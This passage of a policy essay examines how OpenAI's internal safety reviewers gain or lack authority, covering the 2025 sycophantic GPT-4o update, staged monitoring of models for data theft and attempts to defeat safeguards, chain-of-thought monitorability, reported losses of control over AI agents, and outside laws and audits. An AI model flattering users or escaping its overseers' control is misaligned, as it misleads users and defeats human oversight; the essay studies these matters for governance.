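Training also has to balance the Model Spec against other goals. A model first learns to imitate good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers that receive scores for qualities such as correctness, safety, popularity with users and agreement with the Model Spec. The company combines these scores, and the weight it gives each one shapes the finished model. The people who set the weights may therefore have more authority over the design in practice than those who write the Model Spec.

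If training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the document. Changing the document may be right if the rule was bad. But OpenAI has not said that its safety staff must approve such changes, as quality units must at drug companies. The Model Spec usually describes behaviour OpenAI expects to reach within three months, so its content depends heavily on what the people building the models already plan to do.

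In March 2026, OpenAI released tests that cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. Newer models complied more often. OpenAI attributed a small part of the improvement to judging older models by rules written after those models were released. The tests make rules harder to ignore, and an episode a year earlier had shown the need for this.

### The flattering update of April 2025

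On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they want to hear. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025).

The Model Spec already set a requirement by discouraging sycophancy, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured it. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

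The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used this feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

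Changes that look harmless separately can have this effect. In an invented example, a user with no business plan intends to spend all their savings on a café. The model can answer frankly or flatter the user, and each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of two signals.

| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Total if feedback counts for 30% | Total if feedback counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
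| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

If one change raises the weight of user feedback to 30%, the frank answer still scores higher and a test detects no problem. If a second change raises the weight to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, and training then makes the model more likely to flatter.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model. Some thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

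OpenAI had only these impressions as a reason to hold back the update, and it chose to release it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers were at a disadvantage because they had only a feeling to set against numbers. The numbers were also less independent than they looked, because the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that had helped train the model. A model that had learned to please users would naturally do well on that test.

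Over the next two days, staff watched how people used the new version, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

On 2 May, one week after completing the release, OpenAI announced that its safety review would formally treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. The company committed to blocking a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy.

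| Stage | What OpenAI did | Authority behind the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Discouraged sycophancy in the Model Spec but did not test for it before launch | A written requirement that nobody checked |
| Testing | Heard from experts that the model felt slightly off | Advice |
| Launch decision | Gave more weight to the favourable results from users | Advice that managers did not follow |
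| Withdrawal | Restored the previous version | A management decision after the harm became visible |
| New rules | Made behaviour a possible reason to block a launch and added a test | A requirement backed by the company's promise to block launches |

The last stage is a real advance, but OpenAI did not name anyone who could block a launch on these grounds. If the same managers weigh the same kinds of evidence, a tester has a stronger argument than before but still no veto. The new test may matter more, since it gives managers a sycophancy score to consider alongside the popularity score, but a bad score also needs to have consequences. OpenAI already had tests for deception and for hallucination, which is a model's tendency to make things up, but it had mostly used them to track progress rather than to block launches.

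### What ethics staff had already reported

People who worked on ethics at technology companies had faced similar obstacles for years. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied employees whose job was to handle ethical problems, and called them "ethics owners". Their companies trusted talented engineers, technical fixes and the market. To get anything done, ethics owners had to present ethical problems in ways that fitted those beliefs, which risked reducing ethics to whatever the company could easily manage.

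In interviews with practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues found that companies often dealt with such problems only after outside pressure, and that the usual performance measures gave employees little credit for the work. OpenAI's response to the sycophantic update fits the first finding, since the new rules followed a public failure.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues identified three barriers to ethics work. Companies organised their work around product launches, rewarded what they could measure, and reorganised so often that ethics staff kept losing the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. As a result, employees who raised an ethical problem took a personal risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group. The first two barriers fit the position of OpenAI's testers well, because the launch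 was ready and the testers lacked a metric.

These studies rely on staff's own accounts, so they are good evidence of how it feels to argue against a launch but not of how often the objection was right. They also mostly concern ethics work on ordinary products, not tests for dangerous abilities, which usually produce numbers. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics and reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, left in August 2026 after less than a year at the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*.

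### Requirements on training

Unlike rules about behaviour, which apply to the trained model, OpenAI's rules of August 2026 apply to the training itself. The company had previously monitored its internal use of advanced models and its largest reinforcement learning runs, but not every run in which a model used tools such as a web browser. OpenAI said the new rules required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, the model that might have critical hacking ability, they required monitoring of all use with tools.

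The monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. Because the detectors run first, OpenAI does not have to run the investigators on everything.

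OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. If a model needs 1,000 hours of processor time to generate its answers during a test, monitoring would need about 200 more. eWeek described this as giving up a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which overstates the share. Even if a cluster ran only monitored work, monitoring would take 200 of every 1,200 hours, or a sixth, and any other work on the cluster would lower that share. Monitoring still takes a large amount of computing power that researchers would rather use on their models.

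Other new isolation rules require researchers to run model-written code inside a stronger barrier. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that one compromised service does not give a model internet access. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, so these teams were due to resume work first.

These count as requirements because a researcher has to meet them before starting. Amelia Glaese, the vice president who helped present them, said they "vary with the level of risk that we see". According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, she also said that OpenAI was committed to higher safety standards even when they affected the pace of development. But the company has not explained which team drafted the requirements or who can waive them, and they would be much weaker if the managers of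 a delayed run could do so.

OpenAI sets many of its requirements after a failure. In July 2026, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) described a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. Employees who used it saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company thought this confirmed the value of "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing systems gradually and learning from what happens.

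David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, took the opposite view of the same practice. He resigned and wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Robinson wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

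Learning from failures can be a sensible way to set requirements. Microsoft wrote many of its best security rules after studying flaws in products it had already sold. The method suits failures that a company can survive and reverse, such as the update that made OpenAI's model flatter users, which OpenAI withdrew in a few days. It works much less well when a model breaks into other people's computers, because restoring an older model does not undo the damage.

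Some safety staff tried to set a requirement much earlier, when researchers choose a model's architecture, its basic internal design. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. Some architectures might do more reasoning in a form that nobody can read. Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, had worked on agreements between companies to limit such designs. They wrote in their letter that models were already becoming harder to monitor and that developers should not make the problem worse while they rely on monitoring for safety.

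Such a limit would support the August rules, because the automated investigators read a model's reasoning where it is available. Researchers could follow the monitoring rule and still choose an architecture that leaves the monitor little reasoning to read. The three researchers had no formal right to forbid such an architecture, so on the scale of authority their role was advisory. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had been discussing the agreements with executives and board members, who he understood supported the work. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies punishing the researchers for their views and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

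### Do thresholds mean the same thing to everyone?

Builders can prepare for a requirement only if they know when it applies. AI developers try to make that clear with capability thresholds and evaluations, which are standard tests of a model. In OpenAI's framework, the "critical" threshold for hacking describes a model that can find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected systems on its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In principle, a researcher and a safety reviewer can read the definition, check the test results and agree on what has to happen.

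The vocabulary partly worked in August 2026, when the word "critical" led OpenAI to slow its work on Astra, but people used the word in different ways. OpenAI said, based on tests and expert opinion, that it could not rule out critical ability. Fortune reported that the company had determined that Astra presented a critical risk. The difference matters when researchers want to restart, because better tests may remove doubt about what the model can do, whereas a proven ability requires better safeguards.

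The safeguards attached to a threshold can also change. In 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. The company promised to do this cautiously and in public. Even so, a model might need weaker safeguards than an earlier one with the same test results, which makes the threshold a less reliable guide for builders.

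Staff also need to see how the company applies its terms. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that information about safety procedures was split between groups, and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised". An OpenAI spokesperson told the same newsletter that Sandhini Agarwal, who then led the Safety Advisory Group, made all the decisions about which safeguards the evaluations called for. Agarwal left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). If a threshold's meaning depends so much on one person's judgement, the company may lose some of that meaning when the person leaves.

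Evaluations therefore partly serve as a shared vocabulary. They work best when both sides accept the test and know what follows from the result. Saxon's risk managers gained influence by building tools that business managers understood while keeping control of their design. Safety staff would similarly need to control what a passing score means.

### Safety work moves into research

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety teams to report to Glaese, now vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the change, and Saachi Jain took over the role on an interim basis under Glaese. In a memo seen by WIRED, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen wanted safety work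 to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI did this at the end of July and gave the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

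The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that neither side disputed the division of the work by subject. The two sides disagree about whether the result still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

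The case for embedding safety staff in research rests mostly on timing and knowledge. People may file warnings with a central team and then forget them, and its members may know less about a model than the researchers who train it. NASA's safety staff had that problem before the Columbia accident. A reviewer who attends the early meetings can ask for a different design while it is still easy to change. The monitoring rules that add a 20% overhead also appeared within weeks of the merger, and an executive responsible for both research and safety presented them. Such an executive can order researchers to accept the overhead, whereas a separate safety team might only have recommended it.

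The timing is weak evidence, however, because the Hugging Face break-in came to light in the same weeks and would have put pressure on any organizational structure. Critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product. Dividing the work by subject also raises the question of who examines a danger that spans several subjects, such as a model that could steal biological data by hacking.

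Reorganisations themselves do harm, as Ali and colleagues found among ethics staff. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its Mission Alignment team, then 16 months old, in February 2026. A team that lasts little more than a year has few chances to build credibility with researchers.

NASA also moved its technical reviewers closer to the work after 2005, but it kept their funding separate and let them appeal as far as the administrator. OpenAI's safety teams report to the executives responsible for producing the next model. If Jain wanted to hold back a model and Glaese did not, Jain would be opposing a direct superior.

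## When do outside penalties strengthen internal reviewers?

Penalties from outside the company can help a safety manager who has to oppose a direct superior. If a reckless release may bring a fine or a lawsuit, the manager can warn executives about financial losses as well as danger. In the battery example, a larger penalty made management more willing to uphold a veto, which gave the builders a reason to ask for the safety group's criteria.

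A company that fears a penalty might instead write policies, open a compliance office and train its staff, then show all of this to a judge when something goes wrong. If judges accept it as proof of compliance, the company escapes the penalty and has little reason to let the compliance office change its products.

### How complaint procedures became a legal defence

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this second account by studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but didn't define it or list the steps an employer had to take. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she used a survey of 346 organisations to trace when they created anti-discrimination offices and rules. She argued that employers adopted these partly as visible signs of compliance, and that the vague law left them largely free to decide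 what compliance meant.

According to *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999), personnel specialists also promoted internal complaint procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts had clearly treated them that way. Employers thus helped to shape the standard that the Supreme Court adopted in 1998 for some harassment cases. Under that standard, employers could avoid liability by showing both that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures on offer.

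In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,024 federal court opinions on workplace discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Three judicial responses to an employer's procedures became more common over time: mentioning them, treating them as relevant, and deferring to them without asking whether they work.

Suppose the law requires battery makers to take "reasonable care" against fire. A company sets up a safety group, lets the project manager overrule it, and files its reports. After a fire, the company shows a judge 200 reports as evidence of care. If the judge never asks what happened to the recommendations in them, the reports reduce the company's legal risk from ignoring the safety group.

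An office created for show can still do useful work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) covers 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little by itself to bring more women and Black employees into management. Employers who made particular people responsible for progress had the broadest gains, and their training worked better too. Some programmes also worked better at companies subject to federal affirmative action rules, where a manager was typically in charge of compliance. Outside pressure seems to have helped most where it made someone responsible for acting on it.

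### What privacy officers and engineers reported

Corporate privacy is a good test of the two accounts because many companies appointed privacy officers while the law was still vague. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers regarded as leaders in their field, along with regulators and others, in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom.

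The most influential privacy officers worked in the United States and Germany, which had very different laws but left companies a lot to interpret. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and it developed its view of what counted case by case. State laws also required companies to tell customers when their data had leaked. American officers used the threat of an FTC case or an embarrassing leak announcement to get money and a say in business decisions. In Germany, the law required many companies to appoint a data protection officer with protected independence, and elected works councils took an interest in how employers handled staff data. In France and Spain, where the rules were more specific, officers tended to concentrate on compliance tasks.

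When a regulator is active and its standard is vague, executives need somebody who can predict what it will object to, whereas a clerk could handle a law that was just a checklist. That person gains influence by turning the standard into criteria that builders can meet. This is compatible with the battery model, in which vague criteria gave builders no reason to consult reviewers, because here the regulator's standard is vague but the criteria builders receive are not.

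Bamberger and Mulligan chose leading officers, who may have been unusually talented or had unusually receptive employers. These officers were also describing their own importance and may have exaggerated it. The five countries also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of vague law.

Ari Ezra Waldman interviewed engineers, other technologists, and lawyers who drafted privacy notices. *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) reports that privacy barely entered design work. Many engineers understood privacy narrowly, as keeping data secure or giving users notice, and they often had little contact with the people responsible for privacy policy. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman applied Edelman's argument and warned that policies, assessments and audits were becoming substitutes for privacy.

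Both sets of interviews could be accurate. A privacy officer may persuade the chief executive to adopt a strict policy that never reaches the programmer who decides how long an app stores a customer's location. Penalties fall on the company, so executives feel them first. The company needs something else, such as Google's safe libraries or Microsoft's compulsory threat models, to pass that pressure on to its designers.

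Facebook's dealings with the FTC illustrate both accounts. After an earlier privacy case, Facebook had to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy programme every two years. The accountancy firm PwC concluded that the programme worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order. Facebook had to appoint compliance officers whom only an independent board committee could remove, and it had to review the privacy of every new product before launch. The chief executive and the compliance officers had to certify compliance personally. Unlike the earlier assessments, the order gave internal reviewers some protection from management.

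### The pressure on AI developers in December 2026

AI developers face four main sets of outside rules or commitments, in addition to OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general.

| Source | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Use by early December 2026 | Power for internal safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models and serious incidents | $1 million per violation | No penalty appears to have followed yet | Protected ways to report dangers, but no veto |
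| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No veto |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission gained power to fine model developers in August 2026 and does not appear to have used it | Protected roles and resources under the Code, but no veto |
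| White House accord | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | First deadlines fall on 31 December | A duty to check controls and report, but no stated veto |

None of these gives internal safety staff the kind of right that American law gives a drug factory's quality unit.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its full duties fall on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) described the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. Illinois and New York have adopted similar frameworks. Edelman's work suggests that the government's checks will matter most, because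 a company that designs its own safety practices also supplies most of the evidence that they work.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025) limits it to $1 million per violation and allows only the attorney general to sue for it. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million.

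Suppose, as in the battery example, that upholding a reviewer's veto delays a product and costs the company $10 million. Avoiding a single $1 million fine would not justify the delay, even if the fine were certain. Under the EU's rules, a developer with worldwide turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. Removing a 3.4% risk of that maximum fine would justify the delay. These figures leave out lost customers, lawsuits and bad publicity, which may worry a company more than SB 53's fine.

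SB 53 does more to protect reviewers as employees. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law's disclosure rules, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Anyone who reports a problem is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents must also receive a yearly notice of their rights, according to another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025). The law therefore treats safety reviewers as a distinct group and protects their right to report a danger, but it does not give them the authority to stop it.

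New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that cut those limits by 90 percent. The final law also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. If the office asks about the reports it receives, it could develop the kind of expertise that made the FTC's attention useful to privacy officers.

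The EU has the largest fines and pays the most attention to where reviewers are placed within a company. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give risk management enough staff, money, computing power and information. They also agree to make a senior executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management. That executive must not also run core business activities such as research and product development.

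This could matter at OpenAI, where the safety teams report to a vice president of both research and safety. But OpenAI might satisfy the Code by giving the monitoring role to someone else. Its public summary for European regulators assigns oversight to the directors of its Irish subsidiary but does not name the executive who does the monitoring.

The Code could also become a symbol of the kind Edelman described. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) encouraged California to consider developers compliant with its state requirements if they had signed the Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have saved companies from preparing similar documents for several governments, but it would also have let California accept a signature in place of evidence that a company was doing what it had agreed to do.

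### Auditors by the end of the year

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the first of the accord's four layers as controls that monitor what models can do and prevent them from entering other people's systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor also assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved.

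The original accord had no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

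The design resembles a bank's three lines of defence, and it gives reviewers a route to the board that bypasses the managers who build models. But the accord does not specify what the internal team may do if those managers refuse to fix a problem, and it creates no legal duty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The signatories accepted that laws or regulations might eventually follow.

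Facebook's experience suggests asking what the auditors check. An auditor who checks only that an internal team exists and holds meetings can give a good report on a company whose managers ignore the team. A more useful auditor would take ten objections the team had raised and find out what happened to each.

### California sues under older laws

The largest legal threat to an AI developer over safety so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which does not rest on the new laws. In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance,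 but not SB 53.

Both are broad laws that long predate advanced AI. They resemble the vague duties in Bamberger and Mulligan's study, but now have an active enforcer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Its spokesperson responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company also said it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

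In November, several advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, brought a separate case against five developers under the same unfair competition law. They want a court order rather than money, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

Lawsuits like these can help reviewers because they make it expensive to have ignored a warning. OpenAI's incident responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, more than three weeks before the company disclosed the break-in, but advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The next responder who wants to stop a test can point out how that advice might look in court, and an executive who overrules a written objection now has to consider that a prosecutor may read it.

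The same threat gives managers a reason to keep objections out of writing. They may ask reviewers to phone instead of sending a memo, or route every assessment through lawyers to keep it confidential. Aghion and Tirole predicted this kind of withholding, though here people are hiding information from a court. OpenAI's new rule that staff should keep unalterable records of what its models do would make it harder to hide at least the models' behaviour.

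Bonta has asked for a court order as well as penalties, and an order may strengthen reviewers more than the penalties would. A court order or a settlement could require OpenAI to give particular safety staff the power to stop a test, much as the FTC's second order protected Facebook's compliance officers.

### A reason to promise less

SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own safety framework. This gives safety staff an argument they didn't have when frameworks were voluntary, since a manager who skips a promised test may now be breaking the law. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to cut promises from the framework.

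The law lists subjects that a framework must address, including the use of outside assessors, but leaves each developer a lot of freedom over how much to promise. A hypothetical developer that promises 20 safeguards and carries out 18 could owe up to $2 million, while one that promises only five and carries them all out owes nothing. The first developer would still have more than three times as many safeguards in operation.

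A dispute in February 2026 drew attention to this risk. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a model called GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it. Three months later, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain called a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. The timing does not show that the dispute caused the change, and OpenAI also had European duties to meet.

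| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model too dangerous for existing safeguards | OpenAI stops further development of a model with Critical capability | OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk enough |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from experts |
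| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for determining the threats, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether safeguards are sufficient | Its recommendations inform the written reasons for accepting a risk, "as available and appropriate" |
| Models that only staff use | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for risks from getting round oversight |

The differences in the table matter most before release. Under the newer framework, OpenAI may approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model, but there is no equally clear rule for its development. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, long before any customer could have used the models.

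Under the older framework, the Safety Advisory Group had a defined role that nobody could bypass without breaking the company's own rules. Under the newer one, a manager who went ahead without the group's recommendation could argue that the recommendation was not "available".

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* is broader in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections, and has tiers for a model's ability to escape human control. The company describes most of this work as exploratory. It also commits to decide at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and to publish its reasons for material changes to the framework within 30 days.

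OpenAI says it has two documents because they serve different purposes. It wrote the newer one to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, which can go further than the law and define danger differently. The newer framework refers readers to an appendix of the older one for more detail on how OpenAI makes deployment decisions.

There is a reasonable case for this separation. If OpenAI could be fined for missing any goal in the Preparedness Framework, its lawyers might remove the ambitious ones, and safety staff would lose them. With two documents, the company can try out a strict internal rule, such as the one that led it to slow its work on Astra, before it is confident of always meeting it.

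But the separation also removes legal support from the rules reviewers are most likely to need, such as the duty to stop developing a model with Critical capability. If OpenAI broke a promise in the Preparedness Framework, Bonta might still use that as evidence that the company misled the public. This is another reason the older, vaguer laws could be more useful to reviewers than the new one.

The Safety Advisory Group and the heads of safety systems and preparedness may propose updates to the newer framework. The general counsel and several other executives may also propose them. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight".

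## What is lost when reviewers help design what they review?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on models under rules that it can help write. If the group proposed a weak rule, it may be slow to notice that a model following the rule is dangerous.

Suppose the battery company's safety group wrote the layout program and chose the minimum gap between cells. A battery with that gap catches fire, and the company asks the group to investigate. The group would rather find that a cell was faulty than that the gap it chose was too small. The builders stopped thinking about how fires spread once the program took over the job. After two years of product meetings, the safety engineers want the battery to ship as much as anyone else does. The company has a better design process, but the people who were most likely to doubt its results now have reasons not to.

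### Auditors who also sold advice

Much of the evidence on self-review comes from accounting, because audit firms long sold consulting to the companies whose accounts they checked. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 201 bars a listed company's auditor from keeping the company's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audit, among other services. An auditor that did any of these would later have to check its own work. The auditor may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

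Research from around that time gave the ban mixed support. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for other services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. These companies also made larger accounting adjustments of the kind managers can use to move profits between years. But DeFond and colleagues, who studied financially distressed companies, found that auditors with higher consulting fees were no less likely to warn that a client might fail.

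Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz came closer to testing self-review in 2004. They looked at restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, and found no clear link to the fees auditors earned for designing financial systems or doing internal audit work. Restatements were somewhat more common where auditors earned more from unspecified services, and less common where they earned more from tax work. Auditors may have learned things about the business from tax work that helped them find errors.

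These results don't settle the question. A restatement happens only if somebody finds the error, so a lenient auditor could make a client's accounts look more accurate than they are. Auditors who miss a failing company also risk lawsuits and damage to their reputation, which may have kept them honest despite the fees. The studies mainly measure the influence of money, whereas a safety engineer who defends a bad gap is more likely to be protecting a professional reputation. Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that auditors with a conflict of interest often don't realise how far it has affected their judgement. If so, asking the safety engineers to be objective won't help much.

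### Who feels responsible?

The evidence that builders become less careful once someone else is responsible for safety is weaker. The study of 157 American banks suggested that trading managers policed themselves less after a chief risk officer arrived. But the study of diversity programmes found that employers made the most progress when they gave particular people responsibility for diversity. Making someone responsible can therefore help, as long as the builders keep duties of their own. At Microsoft, for example, product teams wrote their own threat models.

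The standard way to divide these duties in a large company is the three-lines model, which Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, examined in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The first line makes and sells the product and owns its risks. Specialists in the second line set and monitor limits, challenge the first line's decisions, and help it manage its risks. The third line is internal audit, which assesses the other two and reports to the board of directors. At the battery company, the product team would be the first line and the safety group the second. An internal auditor might ask whether the safety group had ever tested its minimum gap.

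The second line can then help with design because someone else checks its work. In a later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett explained that a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust that estimate.

The Institute of Internal Auditors published the best-known version of the model in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The revision dropped "of defense" from the name, treated the first two lines as parts of management, and let companies blend or separate the two lines' roles. This flexibility suits a safety group that writes requirements, but it does little to answer an old criticism that the model blurs responsibility. Schuett quoted one version of this criticism: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Critics have also argued that second-line staff work too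 closely with profit-seekers and pick up their attitude to risk. Second-line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% had adopted the model, including 96% of those at financial institutions. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. A survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but their perceptions may not reflect an actual fall in risk.

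### A second engineer's signature

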